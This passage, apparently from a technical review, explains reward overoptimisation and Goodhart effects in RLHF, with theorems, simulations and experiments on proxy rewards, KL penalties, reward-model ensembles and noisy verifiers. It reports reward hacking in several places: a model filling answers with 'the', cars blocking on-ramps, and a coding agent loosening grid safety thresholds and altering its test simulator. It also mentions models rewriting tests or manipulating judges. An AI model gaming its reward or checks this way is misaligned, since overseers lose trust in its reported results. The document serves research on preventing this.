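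| Errors made more common | Probability before | Probability after | Rise in average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Above 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01% | 150 | 0.003 |
| Above 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.0001% | 1,500 | 0.00005 |

The average true value stays the same in every row, because the policy makes answers more likely based only on their errors. With normal errors of the same standard deviation, raising the average error by 15 would take 150 nats instead of 0.15.

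A second theorem shows that if V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence can gain almost no true value. A KL penalty therefore limits real improvement but not the exploitation of huge errors. Kwa and colleagues call this result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

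Selecting answers by score can also fail. With the errors from the table and a normal V with σV = 1, answers that score above 3 have an average true value of about 1.3. The average falls to 0.3 for scores above 10 and 0.03 for scores above 100. A score above 10 requires either an error of about that size, which happens once in a thousand answers, or a true value of nearly 9, which practically never happens. So the highest scores come from the largest errors, and the answers themselves are ordinary. Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens in general when the errors are independent and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values.

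They also simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. In nearly every case, the standard deviation of true value was twice that of the error, so typical scores differed mostly because true values did. With normal errors, the true value of the chosen answer kept rising with n. With three kinds of heavy-tailed error and two distributions of true value, it rose and then fell in all six combinations. In five of them, the decline began at an n between about 100 and 1,000. With an even heavier-tailed error, which had infinite variance, true value showed no significant gain at any n.

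Kwa and colleagues also used PPO to train a language model with one billion parameters. A reward model's score stood in for true value, and the proxy reward was that score plus a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". A controller adjusted the KL penalty toward a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the answers were still reasonable but used "the" somewhat more often. By the end, they consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward had passed a billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this, and Kwa and colleagues do not claim that it happens in every run with heavy-tailed errors.

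### Tests of two reward models

Whether this threatens ordinary RLHF depends on the tails of real reward models' score distributions. Kwa and colleagues tested an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has seven billion, by scoring 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2.

The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could point to a heavy tail.

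Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one they found scored only two or three points above an average answer, and Llama 2 would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama 2 by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

These tests measured only the total, U, so their evidence about the error, X, is indirect. A light-tailed total suggests light-tailed errors, because a heavy-tailed error would normally show up in it. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A model that reads texts of limited length has a largest possible score, so its scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The practical concern is whether they look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

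Even with heavy-tailed errors, training may not find the policies in the proof. Many other policies also have high proxy reward, and a training run may instead raise both the KL divergence and the true value.

The most important limitation is the assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of the true reward. The reassuring theorem about light-tailed errors needs this assumption, though the proof that policies can score highly with a small KL penalty does not. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate the assumption, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured true reward falling under strong optimisation. If reward models have light-tailed errors, independent errors could not explain that fall.

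### Errors that depend on quality

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how dependence between error and quality changes the outcome. Suppose raters judge very good and very bad answers perfectly but are erratic about middling ones. V is normal with σV = 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and their tails are light.

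The average true value is 0.74 among answers that score above 1, 0.57 among those above 2, and 0.34 among those above 3. An answer that scores above 3 is usually a middling one with a large positive error, because answers with a true value that high are rare. As the threshold rises further, the average climbs slowly toward 1, the top of the erratic range. Kwa and colleagues' limit of 0 is wrong here because answers at the top of that range reach high scores most easily. If the errors were independent and normal, the average would grow without limit.

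A simple correlation between quality and error would not have this effect. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the normal case to errors that have a covariance c with true value. For a high threshold u, the average true value is approximately

E[V | U > u] ≈ u · (σV² + c) / (σV² + σX² + 2c)

Its sign is the sign of σV² + c, the covariance between true value and proxy. When the distributions are normal, a proxy positively correlated with quality on ordinary answers therefore helps at every strength of selection, and a negatively correlated one does harm from the first step. Quality can rise and then fall as selection gets stronger only if the errors have a different distribution.

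Heavy-tailed errors can also do more harm when they depend on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The heavy-tailed examples above show the weak form, because the true value falls back to where it started. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form, in which true value is never below zero and averages 1, and worse answers tend to get larger errors. In one version, answers that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.01, so selecting strongly for high scores yields nearly the worst answers available.

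### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures by mechanism. One of these, regressional Goodhart, is the regression to the mean described above. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), it seems the easiest to overcome, since Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to discount a high score. But discounting every score by half leaves the same answer ranked first. The correction changes which answer is chosen only if the developer knows that some scores are less reliable than others, as with the middling answers.

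Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outside the range in which the proxy was accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that underestimates wind speeds beyond those it was built for. Similarly, a reward model fitted only to ordinary answers may score unusual ones inaccurately when training produces them.

Causal Goodhart occurs when training optimizes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example that informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may learn to reward length, and training on it produces longer answers that are no more informative. The robotic hand that moved into its raters' line of sight is another example, because it raised its rating without grasping anything.

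Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own, such as a model that deliberately manipulates its ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its measured curves may no longer hold once models can do that.

The tail theorems that assume independent error describe regressional Goodhart effects, and those about heavy-tailed error arguably describe some extremal ones. In causal and adversarial Goodhart effects, the error depends on what the model does, so a developer cannot rule them out by plotting a reward model's scores.

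### A guarantee from correlation alone

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the base model's behaviour. They make no assumptions about tails or independence. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. Training on it taught self-driving cars to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway moved faster while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as ending up with less true reward than the base model.

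Measure both gains over the base model in standard deviations. Their theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence χ² is one less than the average ratio of an answer's new probability to its old probability, taken over the trained model's answers. For best-of-n, it equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1.

Equal variances in the earlier normal example give a correlation of r = 0.71. If scores are normally distributed, the theorem then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.22 standard deviations for n = 2, 0.32 for n = 4 and 0.21 for n = 8. For n = 16 the bound is below zero, so it guarantees no gain, although the gain would be 1.25 if the errors were independent. A developer who knows only the correlation therefore has a reason to keep selection weak. A lower r calls for a stronger penalty, just as a noisier sensor called for a lower controller gain in the control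 loop.

The theorem also suggests replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared (χ²) penalty. KL uses the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, while χ² uses the ratio itself. From the first row of the heavy-tailed table to the last, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.00005, but χ² rises from about 10⁵ to 10¹⁵. A χ² penalty would therefore have prevented those policies.

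In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment with a language model, the difference between the two penalties was small. The experiment used a larger reward model's score as the true reward. The base model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Those are medians over five runs, and the scores with the KL penalty varied between runs by more than the difference between the two penalties. Finding the best coefficient also required measuring the true reward, which developers cannot do directly.

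### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can fail even without noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies cases where resources are limited and the objective omits something people value. In its example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

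Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, a total of 18.8. It optimises only revenue and engagement, and no value can fall below zero. The total first rises, peaking at 20 when all four equal 5. But the system keeps taking resources from diversity and well-being until both reach zero and the total has fallen to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such a decline is unavoidable for any fixed proxy that leaves something out. They assume that going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that the omitted quantities can fall far enough. They also show that changing the proxy over time can guarantee improvement, as long as the system doesn't waste resources or change the world too much before people can respond. So the speed and delay of correction both matter, as they do in a control loop.

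### When the objective is fixed and the optimiser is strong

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable system can safely maximise it. The objectives they study score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. In their example, a coding agent managing an electricity grid has to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator that tests its code. An agent acting at random would be too incompetent to do either.

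Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold s, which they set no higher than the value that a policy with no information would achieve. Let ε be roughly the value that results from competently pursuing an arbitrary objective, and a the greatest chance that any particular outcome is attainable. A safe proxy must then carry at least

(1/a) · [s·log₂(s/ε) + (1 − s)·log₂((1 − s)/(1 − ε))]

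bits about people's preferences. With s = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs 4 million bits, and a comparison between two answers supplies at most one. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, whereas a reward model relies on such information. Marklund and colleagues also consider outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement stays just as large. Their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a large group nearly always contained at least one attainable outcome, the requirement would be much smaller.

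Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They weaken the optimiser with a KL penalty toward policies chosen without information, much as RLHF does with its reference model. If some of those policies turn out better than others, then for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy within that limit and a strength of optimisation that together do better than no information. The theorem does not give the right strength, so developers have to find it by measurement.

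## How far a model can be optimised against ratings before it gets worse

To find the best strength of optimisation, researchers optimise a model at many strengths against a reward model trained on one set of ratings, then score each result with a separate judge. In experiments from 2020, the judges were people. Most later experiments used a large reward model as the judge, which is much cheaper but gives weaker evidence about human judgment.

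### The decline that people saw

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They used PPO to train a series of models against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked people to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

A little optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked them less, although the reward model predicted that people would like them more. Eventually, the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

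By about 250 nats from the starting point, the model's summaries had become strange. It summarised a post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a complaint about long-term fitness. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge described a landlord who "stubbornly postponees" the repair. Both summaries ended with pleas for help.

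People could easily see that these summaries were bad, so the raters' judgment was not at fault. The reward model had learned from ordinary summaries and gave high scores to text unlike anything its raters had compared.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n with n up to 2,048, selecting by each of three reward models and by ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE gave its best result at a smaller n, and that result was much worse than the best from any of the reward models. The better proxies therefore allowed more optimisation and a larger gain.

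### Replacing the raters with a gold model

Mapping the whole curve this way would take a very large number of human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human raters with a reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels.

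The team then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score along the way. They measured distance from the starting model as d = √KL and found that two simple formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The second formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

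Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They found no comparable formula for the proxy score.

### One curve worked to its peak

Take a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula. These values are only for illustration. The curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero, so

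best d = a/(2b) = 2.5 and best R = a²/(4b) = 1.25

A distance of 2.5 is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n of about 1,400.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

If the early rate of improvement had continued, the gain at the peak would have been a·d = 2.5. The actual gain is half of that, whatever the values of a and b.

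For reinforcement learning, setting the slope to zero gives

best d = e^(a/b − 1) and best R = b·e^(a/b − 1)

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the best distance is e² ≈ 7.4, which is a KL divergence of about 55 nats, and the gain there is 1.48. Reinforcement learning typically uses far more KL than best-of-n to get a similar result, because each update starts from the last one and can also change behaviour unrelated to the reward. A KL budget that suits one method therefore shouldn't be used to set the budget for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

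Both peaks are broad. By the formulas, best-of-n loses 17% of its peak gain at twice the best KL, and reinforcement learning loses 8%. At half the best KL, the losses are 9% and 5%. So a developer can use half or twice the best KL without much harm, as in the one-setting control loop. Larger overshoots do more harm, and best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the best KL and reinforcement learning at about seven times.

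### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, the constant a hardly changed as the reward model grew, while b fell steadily. Larger reward models therefore didn't speed up improvement at the start of training, but they made it last longer.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Guessing gives a prediction loss of 0.693. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once only lowered the loss from 0.686 to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

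The size of the language model had little effect on how far it could be optimised before it got worse. A model with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it was better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. By contrast, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer a theory of why models exploit rewards more as they get smarter. Both claims may be right, because the theory covers models that rewrite their own tests or manipulate a judge, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do.

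Runs with different KL penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL. A larger penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the curve, which stopping sooner would also have done. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL, so it widened the gap between the proxy score and the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warned that these results might depend on their training settings.

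If this finding holds more widely, the penalty weight controls how far training moves the model but doesn't make moving it a given distance any safer. That would fit the InstructGPT results, where a penalty of zero and a very large one both did badly.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new ratings. Suppose that a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, and that a and b stay the same. The total gain is then

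R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

so k rounds add b·d·log k to the gain from a single round. But taken literally, the formula lets every round earn the full peak gain again, so ten rounds could gain ten times as much as one. No real task offers unlimited improvement of that kind, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation of repeated RLHF, most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

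### What a gold model cannot show

In these experiments the labels were correct by definition. If the gold model scored long answers higher for no good reason, long answers counted as better, and a proxy that learned to reward length was accurate. The curves therefore show how badly a reward model predicts its raters' choices when another model is optimised against it. They don't measure any difference between what raters choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

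The gold model and its proxies were also all versions of GPT-3, so they may have made some of the same errors. An answer that exploited a shared error would have raised both scores. Gold reward may therefore peak later in optimisation than ratings from careful human judges would.

The human comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues show that the decline also occurs outside the synthetic set-up. But they covered one task and relatively few levels of optimisation, so they can't confirm the exact shape of the curves.

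### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this problem also occurs with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of the penalty weight β. GPT-4 judged how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

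Performance rose and then fell with all three methods. When the penalty was weak, models often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost at once. The largest declined less, and with IPO it declined little or not at all. In these methods the language model also serves as its own reward model, so the result agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models tolerate more optimisation.

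Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these results well, with about half the error of a curve quadratic in KL. But a curve quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well, so the data support a rise and a fall but don't determine the exact form of the curve.

The developers of such a model also could not have predicted the decline from their training statistics. Among models of the same size, a model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices had no clear relation to the quality of its summaries. Rafailov and colleagues also tried penalising length, which models trained with DPO tend to exploit, but the decline remained.

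Keeping a model close to its starting point may not be safe if more training follows. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models with more cautious DPO training exploited their reward more during later online training. This is probably because the online stage produced answers that were unfamiliar to the reward model, and the earlier caution had not made it better at scoring them.

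### Using several reward models

If one reward model overrates an answer by chance, others may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

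A seven-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of them to imitate disagreement among raters. Best-of-n tests went up to n = 12,500. Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or penalising disagreement among them, prevented any decline, with or without flipped labels. Averaging their scores did not prevent a decline when labels were noisy. The ensembles improved the final result over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

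With PPO, the two cautious methods needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also removed much of the improvement.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula contains all three ways of combining scores:

cautious score = −β · log(average of e^(−score/β))

β is the KL penalty weight. When β is very large, the formula gives the plain average, and as β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. For values in between, penalising disagreement between the models approximates the formula. Suppose four models score an answer 2 and the fifth scores it 7. The average is 3, but at β = 1 the formula gives 2.2. Because a smaller β also means stronger optimisation, stronger correction requires more caution under this formula.

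If all five models score a bad answer 7, though, every version of the formula gives 7. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of rewards but didn't eliminate it, because all the reward models made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

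Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error limits the benefit. If J reward models each have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between them, the variance of the average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the errors of different reward models have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces error variance as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models does better than two independent ones. Error variance matters because choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers whose errors raise their scores. Apart from any offset shared by every answer to a prompt, the chosen answer's score overstates its quality on average by at most √(2v·log n), where n is the number of candidates and v bounds the spread of the average error. For normal errors with σ = 1 and n = 1,000, this limit is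 3.7 with one reward model and 2.9 with five, and it approaches 2.6 as more are added.

Measuring disagreement between reward models can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every reward model overrates long answers by the same amount. Their scores are then identical to those of accurate reward models in a world where long answers really are better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these cases, so the developer needs an outside measure of quality, such as a test that checks the answer.

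### How much optimisation the data can support

The curves by Gao and colleagues show that more comparisons help but give no neat rule for how much. Aouad and colleagues supplied one with the ceiling from the last section. With a KL budget of K nats, M comparisons, a share p of answers relevant to each prompt, and normal true rewards with standard deviation σ, it is

true gain ≤ σ · √(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

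The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the KL budget and once by the data. The first part uses a standard inequality about moving from an old distribution to a new one that is K nats away. For any quantity f,

new average of f ≤ K + log(old average of e^f)

The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so the reward of its answer is normal around the overall mean. Let f be t times the amount by which the reward exceeds that mean, for any positive t. The logarithm on the right is then at most t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

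true gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second part leaves out the KL budget and uses the earlier point that no method can do better on average than picking the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers in the data. Bounding the average reward of that best answer gives the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. In effect, the comparisons impose a second KL budget, and the overall bound depends on the smaller of the two.

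With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, the ceiling rises very slowly.

| Comparisons, M | KL worth using (nats) | Ceiling on true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | 2.26 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.17 |
| 600,000 | 9.4 | 4.33 |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 4.69 |

Doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by 0.16, or about 4%, and ten times as much data raises it by 12%. Best-of-n would need an n of about 16,000 to reach the ceiling for 300,000 comparisons.

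The theorem shows where extra optimisation stops being useful, but it doesn't predict the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. A policy doesn't have to use its whole KL budget, so the ceiling levels off as the budget grows and never falls. The decline comes from training that keeps using the budget to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

A policy will not necessarily reach the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy can get within a factor of about √2 of it, given very large amounts of data and a well-chosen set of comparisons. Their construction compares every pair within one group of answers. With 300,000 comparisons, the group has 774 members, of which about eight are relevant to a given prompt. The best of eight is only about 1.4 standard deviations above average, so at that size the construction falls far short of the ceiling of 4.2.

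### Testing the rule

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them up, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, and used each model to select from n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For every reward model, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any n.

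When labels were exact, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks for all three proxy sizes. The fit was equally good when an approximation of the KL-penalised optimum replaced best-of-n. Rules in which the gain grows with M or √M fit much worse, explaining 57% and 80% of the variation for the smallest proxy.

The team then drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which made 33.6% of labels differ from the gold model's preference. The rule still explained 95–96% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M now fit slightly better than the rule, but the difference was too small to mean much. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels follow the same rule but need more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear.

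These fits are stronger evidence for the slow growth than for the theory behind it. Over the range tested, √(log M) is nearly a linear function of log M, and even with exact labels, the smallest proxy's results fit the two almost equally well, at 99.2% for √(log M) and 99.0% for log M. The results for the two larger proxies distinguished better between the two functions. The researchers also fitted the height and slope of each line to the data, so the experiment didn't test the ceiling's actual value.

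A more basic mismatch is that none of the answers in the training comparisons were candidates for the test prompts. Taken literally, the theorem would then rule out any gain. The reward models improved because they could generalise from one answer to another, which the theory leaves out. Generalisation may have the same diminishing returns as selection, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

### When the proxy never measured quality

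All the curves so far rise before they fall, because each proxy began as a fair guide to quality. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a proxy with no such link to quality. They trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to answer yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, whether or not its answer was right.

The proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, and the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from missing answers. When the trained model answered, it was right 66% of the time, up from 56%, but it answered only about 35 questions.

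The cause may be that the length limit cut off many verdicts. The instructions asked for the verdict at the end, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. Longer responses scored higher, so the model came to fill nearly the whole space. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell truncation apart from a learned habit of not committing to an answer. A test with a higher limit would show which explanation is right.

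In a smaller test during the first tenth of training, accuracy was already falling, from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, with no initial improvement. For a proxy like this, no optimisation is better than any amount of it, and a KL penalty can only slow the damage.

The choice of true reward also affected how bad the damage looked. During training, Sahoo and Shenk tracked a score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Anyone watching that score alone could have missed the collapse, since the test results fell only from about 0.10 to 0.04. The drop was small because the model lost no points for questions it didn't answer.

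The study used one model and one training run, and its proxy was a formula instead of human ratings. It shows how far a proxy can diverge from accuracy, but not how often this happens with human raters.

### Best strength in training and in control

Better measurements justify stronger correction in both the one-setting control loop and Aouad and colleagues' theory. In the control loop, averaging ten readings at each step raised the best gain from 0.095 to 0.27. In the theory, collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the largest useful KL budget by 2.3 nats.

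In the control loop, new disturbances make old readings go out of date. A fixed set of prompts and preferences doesn't drift, so old comparisons stay useful and the ceiling keeps rising as more are collected. However, raising it from 4.2 to 5.2 standard deviations would take about a hundred times as many comparisons, or roughly 32 million.

The closer match in control theory is a Kalman filter without disturbances. As readings accumulate, the filter gives each new one less weight, but the total weight it gives to the data grows, as the useful KL budget does.

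If human raters share a bias, though, more comparisons only let a developer train further toward it with confidence.

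## Whether random rating errors average out

In the one-setting control loop, random sensor errors largely cancel as long as each correction is small. Experiments on language models give mixed evidence on whether random rating errors also cancel. Models trained with an automatic verifier can learn well even when many of its verdicts are wrong at random. But in a 2023 simulation of RLHF, random rating errors were the main reason models got worse under strong optimisation. The results probably differ because the verifier's errors varied randomly from answer to answer, whereas the reward model learned one set of random errors and kept them throughout training.

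### What decides the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors in a verifier affect GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

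Suppose every answer is either good or bad. The verifier accepts good answers at its true-positive rate (TPR) and bad ones at its false-positive rate (FPR). The difference is

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that tosses a coin has J = 0.

Let p be the share of bad answers and z its log-odds, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Raising z slightly increases the log-probability of a bad answer at rate 1 − p and reduces that of a good answer at rate p. Bad answers turn up with probability p and have average advantage A_bad, while good ones turn up with probability 1 − p and have average advantage A_good. The average push on z is therefore

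p(1 − p)·A_bad − (1 − p)p·A_good = −p(1 − p)(A_good − A_bad)

The average reward is TPR for a good answer and FPR for a bad one. Subtracting the group average leaves the gap between them unchanged, so A_good − A_bad = J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Finally, p changes by p(1 − p) per unit of z. With learning rate η, this gives

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where σ = √(a(1 − a)) and a = TPR·(1 − p) + FPR·p is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. Everything on the right except J is positive, so bad answers become rarer if J is above zero and more common if it is below.

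If a verifier accepts 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, J is the difference between those rates, 0.6. When half the answers are bad, σ is 0.5 and the bad share falls at a rate of 0.075η, compared with 0.125η for a perfect verifier. With the same mix of answers, a verifier that accepts 50% of good answers and 60% of bad ones has a J of −0.1, and the bad share rises at about 0.013η.

Rad and colleagues summarise their result as "rate, not fate", because the share of bad answers eventually approaches zero for any J above zero. Noise can still cause a long delay. In units of 1/η, reducing the bad share from 50% to 10% takes 5.3 units with a perfect verifier and 10.4 with a verifier at J = 0.6. Getting down to 1% takes 20 units with the perfect verifier and 75 with the noisy one. When nearly all answers are good, a perfect verifier gives nearly all of them the same reward, so the spread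 of rewards, σ, is small, and dividing by it amplifies the remaining signal. A verifier that randomly rejects good answers keeps σ large, so the signal is amplified less.

With a KL penalty, random errors also change where training ends. The penalty pulls p back toward the reference model's share of bad answers, and training settles where that pull balances the reward. If half of the reference model's answers are bad, the balance is

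log(p/(1 − p)) = −(η/β) · (J/σ) · p(1 − p)

For η/β = 10, training ends with 7% bad answers if the verifier is perfect and 15% if J = 0.6.

### A test on coding problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. They flipped the verdicts of a test suite at random, used no KL penalty, and trained for 1,410 steps on about 10,000 problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs.

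| J | Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The model improved when J was positive, stayed about the same when J was zero, and got much worse when J was negative, as the equation predicts. The experiment was too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

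The equation predicts the speed of change less accurately. At J = −0.1, it predicts that the model will decline at most about a tenth as fast as it would improve with a perfect verifier, whatever the share of bad answers. The perfect verifier produced a gain of 8 points, so the decline should have been about a point, but it was 12.6. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model's answers may have become too long as it got worse. Answers over the length limit automatically received zero reward, which would have pushed J down further.

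The two runs at J = 0.3 also differ, which fits the early stages of learning better than the late stages that Rad and colleagues connect it to. When 87% of programs are bad, a verifier that accepts no bad programs gives few rewards, so σ is small. By the equation, learning then starts more than twice as fast as with a verifier that never rejects good programs. In the late stages, Rad and colleagues' formula favours the verifier that never rejects good programs, but the run with that verifier did worse.

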